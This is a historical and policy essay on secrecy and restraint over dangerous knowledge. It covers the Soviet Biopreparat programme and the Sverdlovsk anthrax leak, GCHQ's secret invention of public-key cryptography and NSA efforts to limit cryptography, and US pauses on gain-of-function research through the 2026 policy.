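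That reasoning was sound for the American arsenal, but a treaty signed by more than 100 countries also made a large secret programme seem less likely, and made those who suspected one seem alarmist. The first annual review of the American programme, in early 1971, had already described the intelligence on Soviet and Chinese germ weapons as inadequate and recommended giving it higher priority.

### Biopreparat

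The Soviet armed forces had run their country's programme since 1928. In the early 1970s, as diplomats were finishing the convention, the Soviet leadership decided to rebuild it around the new science of molecular biology. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist and vice-president of the Academy of Sciences, persuaded Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, that the country had fallen dangerously behind. In 1973 and 1974 the government created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made vaccines, medicines and other civilian products.

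Some of Biopreparat really did the civilian work it claimed to do, which made it an unusually good cover. The same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon, so a visitor who found fermenters and safety cabinets would have had no evidence of a weapons programme. Kissinger had described this problem in 1969. Biopreparat also gave the military access to civilian scientists and, through them, to foreign journals and equipment.

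Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's first deputy director, estimated in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that it employed more than 30,000 people at its peak, and that the whole programme, including military and agricultural laboratories, employed about 60,000. The factory he ran at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan was designed to make about 300 tons of anthrax in a wartime emergency. Defectors' figures deserve some caution, since people who sell their knowledge to a former enemy have reasons to make it sound impressive. But Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas drew on many interviews and documents for *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), the fullest history, and reached a similar total.

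Much of the Soviet programme, like the American one, consisted of the ability to start production quickly. Soviet leaders never ordered the use of these weapons against an enemy, as far as anyone has shown, but they went to great lengths to hide the truth about the programme.

### Sverdlovsk

In early April 1979 people began to die of anthrax in the southern part of Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. A military laboratory in the city, separate from Biopreparat, had released spores into the air, and at least 66 people died. Wampler calls the release the deadliest accident in any Cold War germ weapons programme.

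The authorities blamed meat from infected animals. The KGB confiscated hospital records. When the American government raised the outbreak with Moscow in 1980, Soviet officials repeated this explanation, and in 1988 Soviet doctors came to the United States to present it in detail. Anthrax occurs naturally in the region, and some serious scientists thought the explanation plausible. One of them was Meselson, whose arguments had helped to close the American programme.

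The truth came out partly because two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had hidden tissue samples and notes from the autopsies. The samples and notes showed chest damage typical of people who had inhaled the spores. In 1992 Meselson led a team to the city, where they mapped where the victims had been on the likely day of the release and compared this with the wind direction. They reported in *Science* in 1994 that most victims had been in a narrow strip running south from the military laboratory, and that livestock had died farther along the same line.

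Suspicious outsiders therefore had the right explanation from 1980 but could not prove it for more than a decade. The convention gave them no right to visit the city, and the Soviet Union would have vetoed any action on a complaint to the Security Council.

### The defectors and Yeltsin

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to Paris. He described a programme much larger than Western intelligence had imagined. The British and American governments pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about it in private, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts delayed them, refused to answer some questions and insisted that the work was defensive.

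Alibek helped organize that deception. In December 1991 he joined a return visit to American sites, including Fort Detrick and Pine Bluff. He writes that he had expected to find a hidden programme but found abandoned or converted buildings. He resigned soon afterwards and moved to the United States in 1992.

Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the accident. In April 1992 he banned work that violated the convention, and in May he told a newspaper that military activity had caused the outbreak. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to mutual visits. Experts saw some civilian sites, but Russia never opened its main military laboratories, and the visits stopped in the mid-1990s.

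### Why the Soviet Union kept going

Many people in the Soviet programme believed the Americans were cheating. Alibek writes that he and his colleagues took Nixon's announcement for a cover. Wampler lists possible reasons for the suspicion. A retired American general had claimed in 1964 that spreading bacteria over the Soviet Union could stop an invasion of Western Europe, Nixon's order left room for some offensive research, and the Church committee exposed the CIA's stocks. American intelligence may also have encouraged the suspicion deliberately. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, wrote in 2000 that it had used double agents to tell Moscow that secret germ work was continuing.

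The Soviet belief that the United States was cheating was probably sincere, but it does not explain the expansion well. The Soviet leadership created Biopreparat before the Church hearings, so the CIA's toxin can only have confirmed a decision they had already made. Fear of American cheating was also a reason to want inspections, yet Soviet negotiators consistently opposed them. The Soviet government did not try to find out whether its suspicion was true until 1991, when a single trip changed Alibek's mind.

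Institutional interests explain more. Soviet genetics had barely recovered from Trofim Lysenko, the agronomist whose false theories had official backing for decades, and biologists who wanted modern laboratories found that the military would pay for them. The armed forces got new weapons, the scientists got money and foreign equipment, and the managers got a large network of institutes to run. The American programme had people with similar interests. Admiral Vannoy made their case in October 1969, but he had to persuade diplomats, scientists and budget-minded civilians, while newspapers and Congress watched. No comparable group reviewed the Soviet programme.

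Secrecy kept such a group from forming in the Soviet Union. The programme was so strictly compartmented that many employees knew only that they worked on vaccines or on defence against an American attack. Soviet diplomats defended their country's compliance without knowing that it was in violation. The officials who would have had to answer for the political cost of discovery therefore could not weigh it. By the time Gorbachev's foreign ministry learned enough to object, tens of thousands of people depended on the work.

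Physicists adopted secrecy in 1940 to keep knowledge from an enemy. The Soviet managers also kept it from the people in their own government most likely to stop them.

Regis, in the book that Tucker reviewed, calls Nixon's decision naive and one of the "grandest failures in recent political history", because other countries went on making the weapons. Tucker finds this too harsh, and argues in Issues in Science and Technology that many more states would probably have pursued germ weapons if the United States had kept its own. Neither claim is easy to test, since nobody can count the programmes that governments decided against. But Regis's criticism depends on an American arsenal restraining the Soviet one, and there is little reason to think it would have, since Soviet leaders believed that they faced an American programme and responded by building their own weapons.

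### Russia's compliance since 1992

The convention still has no inspectors. Its members spent much of the 1990s negotiating a protocol that would have added monitoring. Wampler writes that the George W. Bush administration rejected the protocol in July 2001, citing doubts that it could detect cheating and fears for defensive research and companies' confidential information. Spiers had foreseen much the same complications in 1969.

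In its April 2024 compliance report, the State Department assessed that Russia maintains an offensive germ weapons programme and is violating the convention. It had reached the same conclusion in its reports since 2021. The published versions include little of the evidence, so outsiders cannot judge how strong it is. Russia denies the charge and accuses the United States of running military laboratories in Ukraine. In 2022 it became the first country to take a formal complaint under the convention to the Security Council, where only Russia and China voted for its proposed investigation.

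## What became of the cryptography that GCHQ and the NSA kept secret?

Outsiders rediscovered almost all of it. In the early 1970s, mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, invented the kind of encryption that now protects online payments. GCHQ kept it secret until 1997, long after American academics had found and published the same methods. The US National Security Agency (NSA) tried to slow the spread of cryptography through patent secrecy, a review of academic papers and export controls, but had little lasting success.

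Unlike anthrax, encryption injures nobody. Its danger to an intelligence agency is that foreigners can use it to protect messages the agency wants to read. GCHQ and the NSA also protected their own governments' messages, so they wanted good ciphers for themselves and weaker ones for everybody else.

### Encryption without a shared key

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a key, the secret information that scrambles and unscrambles the text. Couriers carried keys around the world, and any courier might sell them. Public-key encryption removes the need to deliver a secret key. In *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*, Singh compares it to a padlock. The recipient gives open padlocks to anyone who wants one and keeps the only key, so anyone can lock a box that only the recipient can open.

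In 1969 the British military, which expected that every soldier would soon carry a radio, asked James Ellis of GCHQ to look into the cost of distributing keys. Ellis assumed, like everyone else, that sender and recipient had to share a secret. He changed his mind when he read a wartime Bell Telephone report on protecting phone calls. In its scheme, the recipient would add noise to the line and, knowing exactly what the noise was, subtract it. An eavesdropper would hear only the noise. The speaker needed no key, because the recipient did part of the encrypting.

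The proof that written messages could work the same way came to him in bed one night and took a few minutes, according to Ellis, in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*. Ellis (1970), in *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*, imagined three enormous look-up tables that anyone may see:

1. The recipient picks a secret random number, looks it up in the first table and sends the sender the result.
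2. The sender looks up that result together with the message in the second table, and sends back the scrambled text he finds there.
3. The recipient looks up the scrambled text together with the secret number in the third table, which gives the original message.

An eavesdropper with copies of all three tables still has no practical way to recover the message, because the entries are in random order. The only way to work backwards is to search, and a message of 100 bits (binary digits) has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values. Nobody could build the tables either, since the largest would need 2²⁰⁰ entries. Ellis had shown only that the idea was not contradictory. GCHQ still needed a calculation that behaved like the tables, and Ellis thought he knew too little number theory to find one.

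### Cocks's method, with small numbers

GCHQ's mathematicians looked for such a calculation for three years. Clifford Cocks, who had studied number theory, joined in September 1973 and heard about the problem from his mentor about six weeks later. He solved it in half an hour, by his own account in *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography* (Singh, 1999). *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973) sets out the method in about a page. The method works with remainders. "Mod 35" means the remainder after dividing by 35.

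1. The recipient chooses two prime numbers, 5 and 7, keeps them secret and publishes their product, 35.
2. The sender's message is the number 2. He raises it to the power 35 and keeps the remainder: 2³⁵ mod 35 = 18. He sends 18.
3. The recipient subtracts 1 from each prime and multiplies the results: 4 × 6 = 24. She then looks for a number that, multiplied by 35, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 24. That number is 11, because 35 × 11 = 385 = (16 × 24) + 1.
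4. She raises 18 to the power 11 and keeps the remainder: 18¹¹ mod 35 = 2, the original message.

The last step is easy to check by hand. The remainder of 18² is 9, that of 18⁴ is 11 and that of 18⁸ is 16. Since 11 = 8 + 2 + 1, the answer is the remainder of 16 × 9 × 18 = 2,592, which is 2. The method works because raising a number to the power 35 and then to the power 11 is the same as raising it to the power 385. The remainders repeat every 24 powers, so the 385th power has the same remainder as the first. (Cocks's note reaches the same answer through two smaller calculations, one for each prime. The rule that produces the 11 is in Ellis's history.)

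An eavesdropper who sees 35 and 18 needs the 11, and the known way to get it is to factor 35. That is easy with 35, but large primes are very hard to recover from their product, even though multiplying them is easy. Cocks estimated that the work of factoring a number grows roughly with its fourth root. For a 100-digit number, that is about 10²⁵ steps, which would take a machine doing a billion steps a second some 300 million years. The recipient's work grows only with a small power of the number of digits. Mathematicians have since found much faster ways to factor, so modern systems typically use numbers of more than 600 digits.

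Malcolm Williamson, a school friend of Cocks who had also joined GCHQ, did not believe Cocks's method worked. He took the problem home, against the rules, and spent five hours looking for a flaw. Instead he found another method, which he wrote up that January in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (Williamson, 1974). He later simplified it into a way for two people to agree on a secret number without sending it. Suppose everyone knows the numbers 2 and 11. One person secretly picks 3 and sends 2³ mod 11 = 8. The other secretly picks 4 and sends 2⁴ mod 11 = 5. The first computes 5³ mod 11, the second computes 8⁴ mod 11, and both get 4. An eavesdropper sees only the 8 and the 5 being sent. With large numbers, nobody knows a practical way to work out the shared secret from those.

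Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published this key exchange in November 1976. The next year Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT announced what was essentially Cocks's method, now called RSA after their initials. Cocks learned of it from *Scientific American*.

### Why GCHQ did not use it

GCHQ did not use the new methods, mainly because of cost. Ellis had been trying to save money on keys, but the methods needed special hardware and would have been slow even with it. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, Cocks says GCHQ thought hard about using them and decided, "quite correctly at the time", that they were too expensive.

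The computing time needed depended on what GCHQ meant to do with the method, though. In *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption*, Williamson (1976) estimated that a minicomputer would need about five minutes to produce 1,600 bits of key. He proposed adding this key directly to the message, which uses one bit of key for every bit of text. Five minutes of computing would therefore have protected a couple of hundred characters. The same 1,600 bits would have supplied 28 keys for DES, an American cipher of the period, and each of those could have protected far more text. People now mostly use public-key methods this second way, to agree on a short key for a faster cipher.

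Williamson also worried that the method might not be secure. He wrote that he had "come to doubt the whole theory", because he could not prove that an interceptor had no shortcut. He admitted that nobody could prove this for ordinary ciphers either, and nobody has done so since. Campbell, in *Going to War over Prime Numbers*, blames the closed workplace, since an academic with the same doubts could have asked the best mathematicians in the world. This is only partly fair, because Williamson wanted help from someone who knew more number theory, and GCHQ had Cocks. But Williamson also regretted that he could not follow the published research on how much work a calculation requires, the subject he most needed. Outside experts could not have given him a proof, but many could have tried and failed to break the method, and most of the confidence in RSA comes from failed attempts of this kind.

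Public-key cryptography had few obvious users when GCHQ invented it. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, points out that armies hand down keys through the chain of command, and soldiers seldom need to talk securely to strangers. In his 1970 report, Ellis called setting keys remotely a "very profitable use" for such a system, so Schneier goes too far in concluding that GCHQ never saw its invention as a way to distribute keys. But the papers GCHQ has released don't describe digital signatures, which let anyone check who sent a message and which online commerce also needs. Cocks says that hardly anyone outside government had a professional interest in cryptography then, and that he did not foresee where the technology would go.

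This was mostly an unrecognised invention and only slightly a case of restraint. GCHQ considered using it and concluded that the gain would be too small. It classified the work because it classified all such work. It came closest to making a real choice in 1976, when Diffie and Hellman applied for a patent. Williamson wanted to go public to block them, and his managers refused. Even then, they did not see the value of what they were giving up. According to Singh, they began to regret the decision in the early 1980s.

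### The announcement in 1997

By the mid-1980s GCHQ had nothing left to protect and wanted to impress customers outside the military, so it considered publishing a paper in 1984. Its managers dropped the idea after the retired intelligence officer Peter Wright embarrassed the government with his memoir *Spycatcher*.

GCHQ ended the secrecy because it had become awkward. In 1997 Cocks was due to present unclassified work on RSA at a conference in Cirencester. If someone in the audience had asked whether he invented RSA, the rules would have required him to lie, so GCHQ let him open his talk on 18 December with a short history, about three weeks after Ellis died on 25 November.

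GCHQ released the old papers only as web pages, and Judith Field, who chaired the British Society for the History of Mathematics, complained to Campbell that nobody could tell whether the agency had improved them. *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article by Bomgardner from the NSA's history centre, has since removed most of that doubt by describing an internal NSA memorandum of October 1976 that cites Williamson's top secret paper of 1974. The memorandum's author, Andrew Arenth, had read Diffie and Hellman and concluded that non-secret encryption was "a 'SECRET' no longer".

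### The attack that IBM and the NSA kept quiet

IBM kept a cryptographic secret for about sixteen years. In the mid-1970s it designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the American government adopted in 1977 for unclassified data. Banks also used it. The government published the whole cipher but not the reasons for its design, and IBM would not explain them.

*The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) finally disclosed that the DES design team, which included Don Coppersmith, knew by 1974 of a powerful attack now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets the target machine to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a way he has chosen. The machine mixes the same key into both messages of a pair, so the key cancels out when he compares them, and he can follow the difference through the cipher without knowing the key. DES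 repeatedly passes the text through small tables that turn six bits into four. A given difference going into a table makes some differences coming out more likely than others. When the attacker sees the final difference he was hoping for, he can deduce part of the key.

IBM chose the tables to resist this attack. For any input difference there are 32 possible pairs of inputs, and the designers allowed no more than eight of them to produce the same output difference. Each table on the path therefore multiplies the attacker's chance of success by at most a quarter, and the designers arranged the wiring so that a difference had to pass through many tables. If the tables are treated as independent, the chance after 20 of them is less than one in a trillion. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir later worked out an attack on the full cipher, but it needed about 160 trillion chosen messages, too many to be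 practical.

After talking to the NSA, IBM agreed not to explain the design of DES, because doing so would have revealed the attack and reduced the American lead in cryptography. Outsiders suspected that the silence concealed a weakness. Shamir showed an attack on a shortened DES in 1989 without explaining how it worked. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and Biham and Shamir soon followed with several papers.

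People who used DES benefited from the secret without knowing it. Designers of other ciphers did not, including those at the Japanese company NTT, whose cipher Murphy attacked. Coppersmith more or less says that the arrangement was meant to protect Americans while leaving foreigners exposed. It is unclear whether the NSA used the attack to read foreign messages in those years, so the case shows only that IBM and the NSA withheld it from publication.

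The NSA also weakened DES by shortening its key. It wanted IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56, according to an internal NSA history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) in Stanford's alumni magazine. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker has to try, so the compromise made trying every key 256 times easier. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978) concluded that the NSA had persuaded IBM that a shorter key was enough but had not tampered with the design. At a 1976 workshop, most participants thought that a machine to try every key would cost $10 million to $12 million and take years to build. Bobby Ray Inman, who directed the NSA from 1977, told Corrigan-Gibbs that the aim was privacy against everyone except "a country with a dedicated effort". That aim fits both changes,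 since the tables protected against clever attacks while the short key remained open to an attacker with a very large budget.

### Secrecy orders

The NSA had much less influence over academics than over IBM. In April 1977 two of its officials visited the National Science Foundation and suggested that a presidential directive gave the NSA control over all work on cryptography. The foundation's lawyers had investigated a similar claim two years earlier and found no such law, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). The foundation agreed to let the NSA comment on grant proposals but would not accept secret objections. This gave the agency little protection. According to the agency's own history, as reported by Corrigan-Gibbs, it had approved the grant Rivest used for RSA because the proposal was too vague for it to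 "spot the threat".

In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer warned the engineers' association publishing Hellman's papers that it might be violating arms export rules. A Senate committee found that he had acted on his own. Stanford's lawyer told Hellman that publication was legal, but advised him to present his students' papers himself at a conference that October because a professor could survive a prosecution better than a student could. No one was prosecuted.

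The next year the NSA tried using patent law. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can forbid an inventor to patent or disclose an invention if the head of an agency thinks disclosure would harm national security. George Davida of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee received such an order for a cipher device he had developed with a National Science Foundation grant. Four inventors of the "phasorphone", a $100 scrambler for telephones and CB radios, received another. Time reported that they had already turned down research contracts and consulting work from the NSA.

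Both orders caused an outcry, and the government lifted them within months. *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock* (1978), apparently about Davida's case, credits the reversal to the university's administration, which had gone around the official appeals process. Inventors without such connections had poor prospects. The House committee found that no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was appropriate, and that inventors had filed only about one compensation claim per thousand orders.

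Secrecy orders were poorly suited to controlling academic cryptography because they affect people who apply for patents. A researcher who published without applying gave up ownership but never came to the patent office's attention. Inman testified that the NSA had seven orders in force. The law is still in force, and Aftergood (2014), in *Invention Secrecy Orders Reach a 20 Year High*, counted 5,520 orders across all technologies that September.

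### Voluntary review

Inman asked an NSA panel what to do about academic research, and it gave him three choices: do nothing, seek a new law or rely on voluntary cooperation. He tried for a law first, but the agency's history describes the bill as "dead on arrival". He then turned to persuasion, which was new for an agency that had barely acknowledged its own existence. The American Council on Education convened a group of academics and officials, and in 1981 the group recommended that authors voluntarily send their papers to the NSA, which could ask them to make changes or not to publish. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

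This pre-publication review resembled the one that American physicists accepted in 1940, but the physicists had a war to persuade them and only a few journals to watch, unlike cryptographers in the 1980s. Hellman thought researchers would "give 100 talks" about a result before submitting it. The scheme lasted about a decade, and Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it broke down because the uses of cryptography multiplied. In the RAND study *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) adds that the early consensus faded partly because the government stopped consulting outsiders. The two explanations fit together because, once banks and software companies depended on encryption, asking academics to wait before publishing was no longer enough.

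Hellman was right that a computerized economy would need encryption, but he isn't proud of how he decided to publish. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that in the heat of the dispute he listened to his ego and didn't try to work out what was right.

### Export controls

The government still classed encryption products as munitions, and companies could export strong ones only if they gave the authorities a way to get the keys. These controls lasted longer than the attempts to restrain research because they covered products rather than ideas.

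The U.S. government's restrictions on cryptography failed when ordinary businesses needed encryption too. In 1996 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, concluded that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm. Software companies wanted to sell abroad, and several people argued in court that the First Amendment protected computer code as speech. Within a few years the government had lifted most of the restrictions.

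Vermeer thinks the export controls probably slowed the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but determined users, who presumably worried the NSA most, got it anyway. American companies lost sales to foreign competitors. To comply with the controls, engineers built deliberately weak "export-grade" options into common standards, and attackers could still exploit some of these in 2015. The NSA's worst fear did not come true. Inman recalls that foreigners adopted encryption much more slowly than he had expected, because for years there was little demand for it.

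### What a closed workforce made possible

GCHQ kept its secret for decades largely because its mathematicians did not need to publish. They had salaries, security clearances and colleagues who could check their work. They also shared ideas freely with each other. A mentor passed Ellis's problem to Cocks, thinking it would amuse him, and Cocks told Williamson about it. Cocks told the magazine Chalkdust that people at GCHQ share half-finished ideas more readily than academics do, since nobody much cares who solves a problem. Unlike the young physicists of 1940, who gave up credit that their careers depended on, GCHQ's mathematicians had jobs that never offered it.

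The secrecy held up well under pressure. In 1982 Diffie, who had heard rumours, travelled to Cheltenham and took Ellis to a pub. As Diffie remembers it, Ellis eventually said, "you people did much more with it than we did." In his own classified account of the evening, which Bomgardner quotes, Ellis gave away practically nothing and walked a tipsy Diffie around town until he could drive. Ellis had good reason to tell his superiors that version, but he revealed no technical detail in either.

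The inventors lost recognition and money because their work was secret. Ellis's family did not know what he had achieved, and Cocks could tell only his wife, who also worked at GCHQ. In 1996 the company that sold RSA products was bought for $200 million. Williamson regretted that GCHQ had not patented the work, but he and Cocks both told Singh that they accepted the terms. The United States sometimes paid its secret inventors afterwards. In 1956 Congress passed a special law to give the army codebreaker William Friedman $100,000 for cipher machines he could not sell, and it did the same for two colleagues.

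The public lost less than the length of the secrecy suggests, because Diffie, Hellman and the MIT group published within a few years of the British discoveries, and computers had been too slow to make much use of them earlier. The secrecy also hurt governments themselves. Campbell reports that a leading American designer of systems to verify arms control treaties first learned of RSA from *Scientific American*, as the public did, and started work at once. By 1986 the method was protecting instruments buried around a Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. The NSA had known of the British work for at least a decade, but nobody there had told him.

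## What did the pauses on gain-of-function research stop?

The pauses delayed a few dozen research projects, and the most famous experiments were finished before any pause began. Gain-of-function research gives a biological agent new or stronger properties. The disputed experiments make the agent more dangerous, for example by helping a flu virus spread between mammals. GCHQ's mathematicians did their work and kept it secret, but during a pause, scientists are asked not to do the experiment. Biologists tried this with genetic engineering in 1974, and there have been three pauses on gain-of-function research since 2012.

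### The model of 1974

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that can live in the human gut. Colleagues objected, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to defer experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from animal viruses. Nobody could enforce the moratorium, but no one is known to have broken it.

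The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the estimated risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines based on this agreement the next year. NIH relaxed the guidelines once the feared hazards failed to appear, but did not propose replacing them until August 2026, in its *Request for Comment* (2026).

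The later pauses relied increasingly on the government:

| Pause | Who imposed it | What it covered | What enforced it | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–75 | Leading biologists | Two kinds of recombinant DNA experiment | Colleagues' opinion | A conference agreed on precautions |
| 2012–13 | 39 flu researchers | Making H5N1 bird flu spread more easily between mammals | Their own promise | The researchers ended it |
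| 2014–17 | The White House | Federally funded work that could make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | Loss of funding, with exemptions | A review system replaced it |
| 2025 onwards | President Trump | Federally funded work on any agent, if it might have one of seven outcomes | Loss of funding, without exemptions | It had not ended by September 2026 |

### Sixty days that became a year

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but it has killed about half of those known to have caught it. In 2011 two groups altered the virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one group in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. That December, a board that advises the American government on biosecurity recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat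 the work.

On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, promised to stop such experiments for 60 days. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* describes the halt as a way to give the community time. Sixty days was far too short to agree on rules, and the halt lasted a year. When the researchers ended it in January 2013, they said that colleagues working in the United States or with American money should wait until the US government had set its conditions. The government released two documents on such research the next month.

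The halt did not keep the original results secret. In March 2012 the advisory board reviewed revised manuscripts and changed its mind, though it split 12 to 6 over Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in full in May, and *Science* did the same with Fouchier's in June. The only legal obstacle came from the Dutch government, which made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he sent his final manuscript.

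So the researchers postponed follow-up experiments. This was a real sacrifice, but a fairly small one for the leaders of the field. Fouchier and Kawaoka had already made their discoveries, whereas Joliot's group in 1939 risked losing credit for one to a rival.

### The funding pause of 2014

In the summer of 2014, American government laboratories had a run of accidents. Dozens of staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have been exposed to live anthrax, a CDC flu laboratory had shipped a sample contaminated with H5N1, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. These accidents didn't involve gain-of-function experiments, but they made it harder to argue that the best laboratories don't make mistakes. In October the White House stopped new funding for work that could make the flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible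 in mammals. It asked researchers who already had funding for such work to stop voluntarily.

The pause stopped 21 projects, according to Francis Collins, then the director of NIH. NIH later exempted ten of them, five on flu and five on MERS. Some of the MERS researchers needed to adapt the virus to mice to test treatments. Only the other 11 projects stayed paused for the full three years.

Whether the pause applied to an experiment also depended on guesses about what the experiment would produce. In 2016 NIH asked whether the pause covered a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that paid for work on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. EcoHealth argued that it did not, and NIH agreed, on condition that the work stop if a hybrid virus grew more than ten times better than its parent. The funder and the grant holder had thus settled between themselves whether a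 national pause applied. In 2021 NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to report promptly that mice infected with one hybrid had become sicker than expected. EcoHealth disputed this. The viruses in these experiments were distant relatives of the one that causes covid.

It is very hard to say how much danger the pause removed. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a leading advocate of tighter rules, and Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University estimated that each year of work with a transmissible flu virus in one laboratory had between a 1 in 10,000 and about a 1 in 800 chance of starting a pandemic. They multiplied the recorded rate of accidental infections in high-security laboratories, about 2 per 1,000 years of a laboratory's work, by an assumed 5 to 60 per cent chance that an infection with such a virus would start a pandemic. Fouchier replied with a calculation based on his own laboratory's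 precautions, which put the risk at less than one pandemic in 33 billion years.

If all 11 projects were as risky as work on transmissible flu, an assumption that favours the pause, then stopping them for three years avoided 33 laboratory-years of that risk. On Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, this prevented a 0.3 to 4 per cent chance of a pandemic, which would easily justify the delay. On Fouchier's figures, it prevented a chance of about one in a billion. Much of the gap depends on whether one trusts the general accident record or a particular laboratory's safeguards, and the two sides don't agree that any pandemic has settled the question.

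### The reviews that followed

NIH ended the pause in December 2017, when the health department introduced a system for reviewing projects that might create a pandemic pathogen. The agency funding such a project had to refer it to a departmental committee, which met in private. Agencies referred a handful of projects in the first five years. The committee approved new flu work by Kawaoka and Fouchier.

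Covid exposed a gap in these rules because it kills a small share of the people it infects but spreads very easily. The advisory board's draft proposals of 2022 would have extended reviews beyond pathogens that kill a large share of those they infect. According to Zimmer and Mueller (2022), the board also discussed software that could work out how to make a pathogen spread faster.

The White House adopted a new policy in May 2024. It covered more experiments than the old rules but was narrower than the earlier proposal, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The policy nearly satisfied both camps. Lipsitch gave it an A minus, as Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported, and complained mainly that the public would learn too little about the research under review. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert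 at Johns Hopkins who has often warned against obstructing useful research, was also broadly favourable, though she said much would depend on how officials interpreted it.

Nobody found out how the policy would have worked. Institutions had prepared for it to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). But on 5 May, President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days.

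### The tuberculosis projects

Trump's order also imposed a new pause. In June, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) told researchers that the agency would end its support for dangerous gain-of-function work in "countries of concern" and in countries with inadequate oversight. It would suspend all other such work at least until the new policy was in place and would not consider requests for exceptions.

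By July 2025, NIH had suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 on tuberculosis. This was odd because scientists don't usually expect tuberculosis to cause a sudden pandemic. It kills more than a million people a year, but it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it.

This happened because one of the seven outcomes listed in the order is making an agent resistant to useful treatments, and NIH had flagged 12 of the tuberculosis awards for that outcome. According to Treatment Action Group, most of the suspended studies used common techniques to find the genes that help the bacterium resist antibiotics, survive treatment or evade the immune system. Some of the others aimed to weaken the bacterium.

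NIH's specialists had not wanted to stop all of this work. The Washington Post reported that Matthew Memoli, the agency's principal deputy director, added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that reviewers had judged safe to the list of projects to be paused. NIH's statement, reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, gives much the same facts but says the staff were supposed to list every project that might fall under the definition and had "inappropriately made an assessment" of which ones did. Memoli ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause, with final decisions to be made under the forthcoming policy.

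That makes sense for a pause of a few weeks, but the policy arrived more than ten months after Trump's deadline, and even then the pause continued. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*, reported that 40 projects were still on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis. The pause on a few of them had puzzled scientists, because those projects studied the antibodies people make against deadly viruses and did not use pathogens directly.

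### Seven prohibited outcomes

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July 2026, and the White House released it eight days later. Earlier American rules were built around lists of pathogens. The new policy covers any biological agent and asks what the research might do to it. Federal agencies may not fund work that aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of these outcomes:

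1. Making the agent's effects more harmful.
2. Disrupting immunity or the effectiveness of a vaccine.
3. Making the agent resistant to useful drugs or other measures, or harder to detect.
4. Making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread.
5. Changing which species or tissues it can infect.
6. Making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it.
7. Creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

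The ban covers research with an outcome on the list only if the research could also cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that fills hospitals, serious losses to agriculture or an information hazard. Without this second condition, the ban would cover harmless work that biologists do routinely. For example, a student who grows bacteria with an antibiotic-resistance gene has made them resistant to a drug, which is on the list. A footnote adds that the potential benefit of research towards vaccines and treatments should be weighed against the possible harm. Someone therefore has to judge the risks and benefits to decide whether the ban applies.

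The policy has a separate category for research that "could potentially" lead to one of the outcomes. Agencies can fund this research if a review establishes that it will not become prohibited work. A project falls into the category only if experts expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are possible but very unlikely.

### Attestations, audits and penalties

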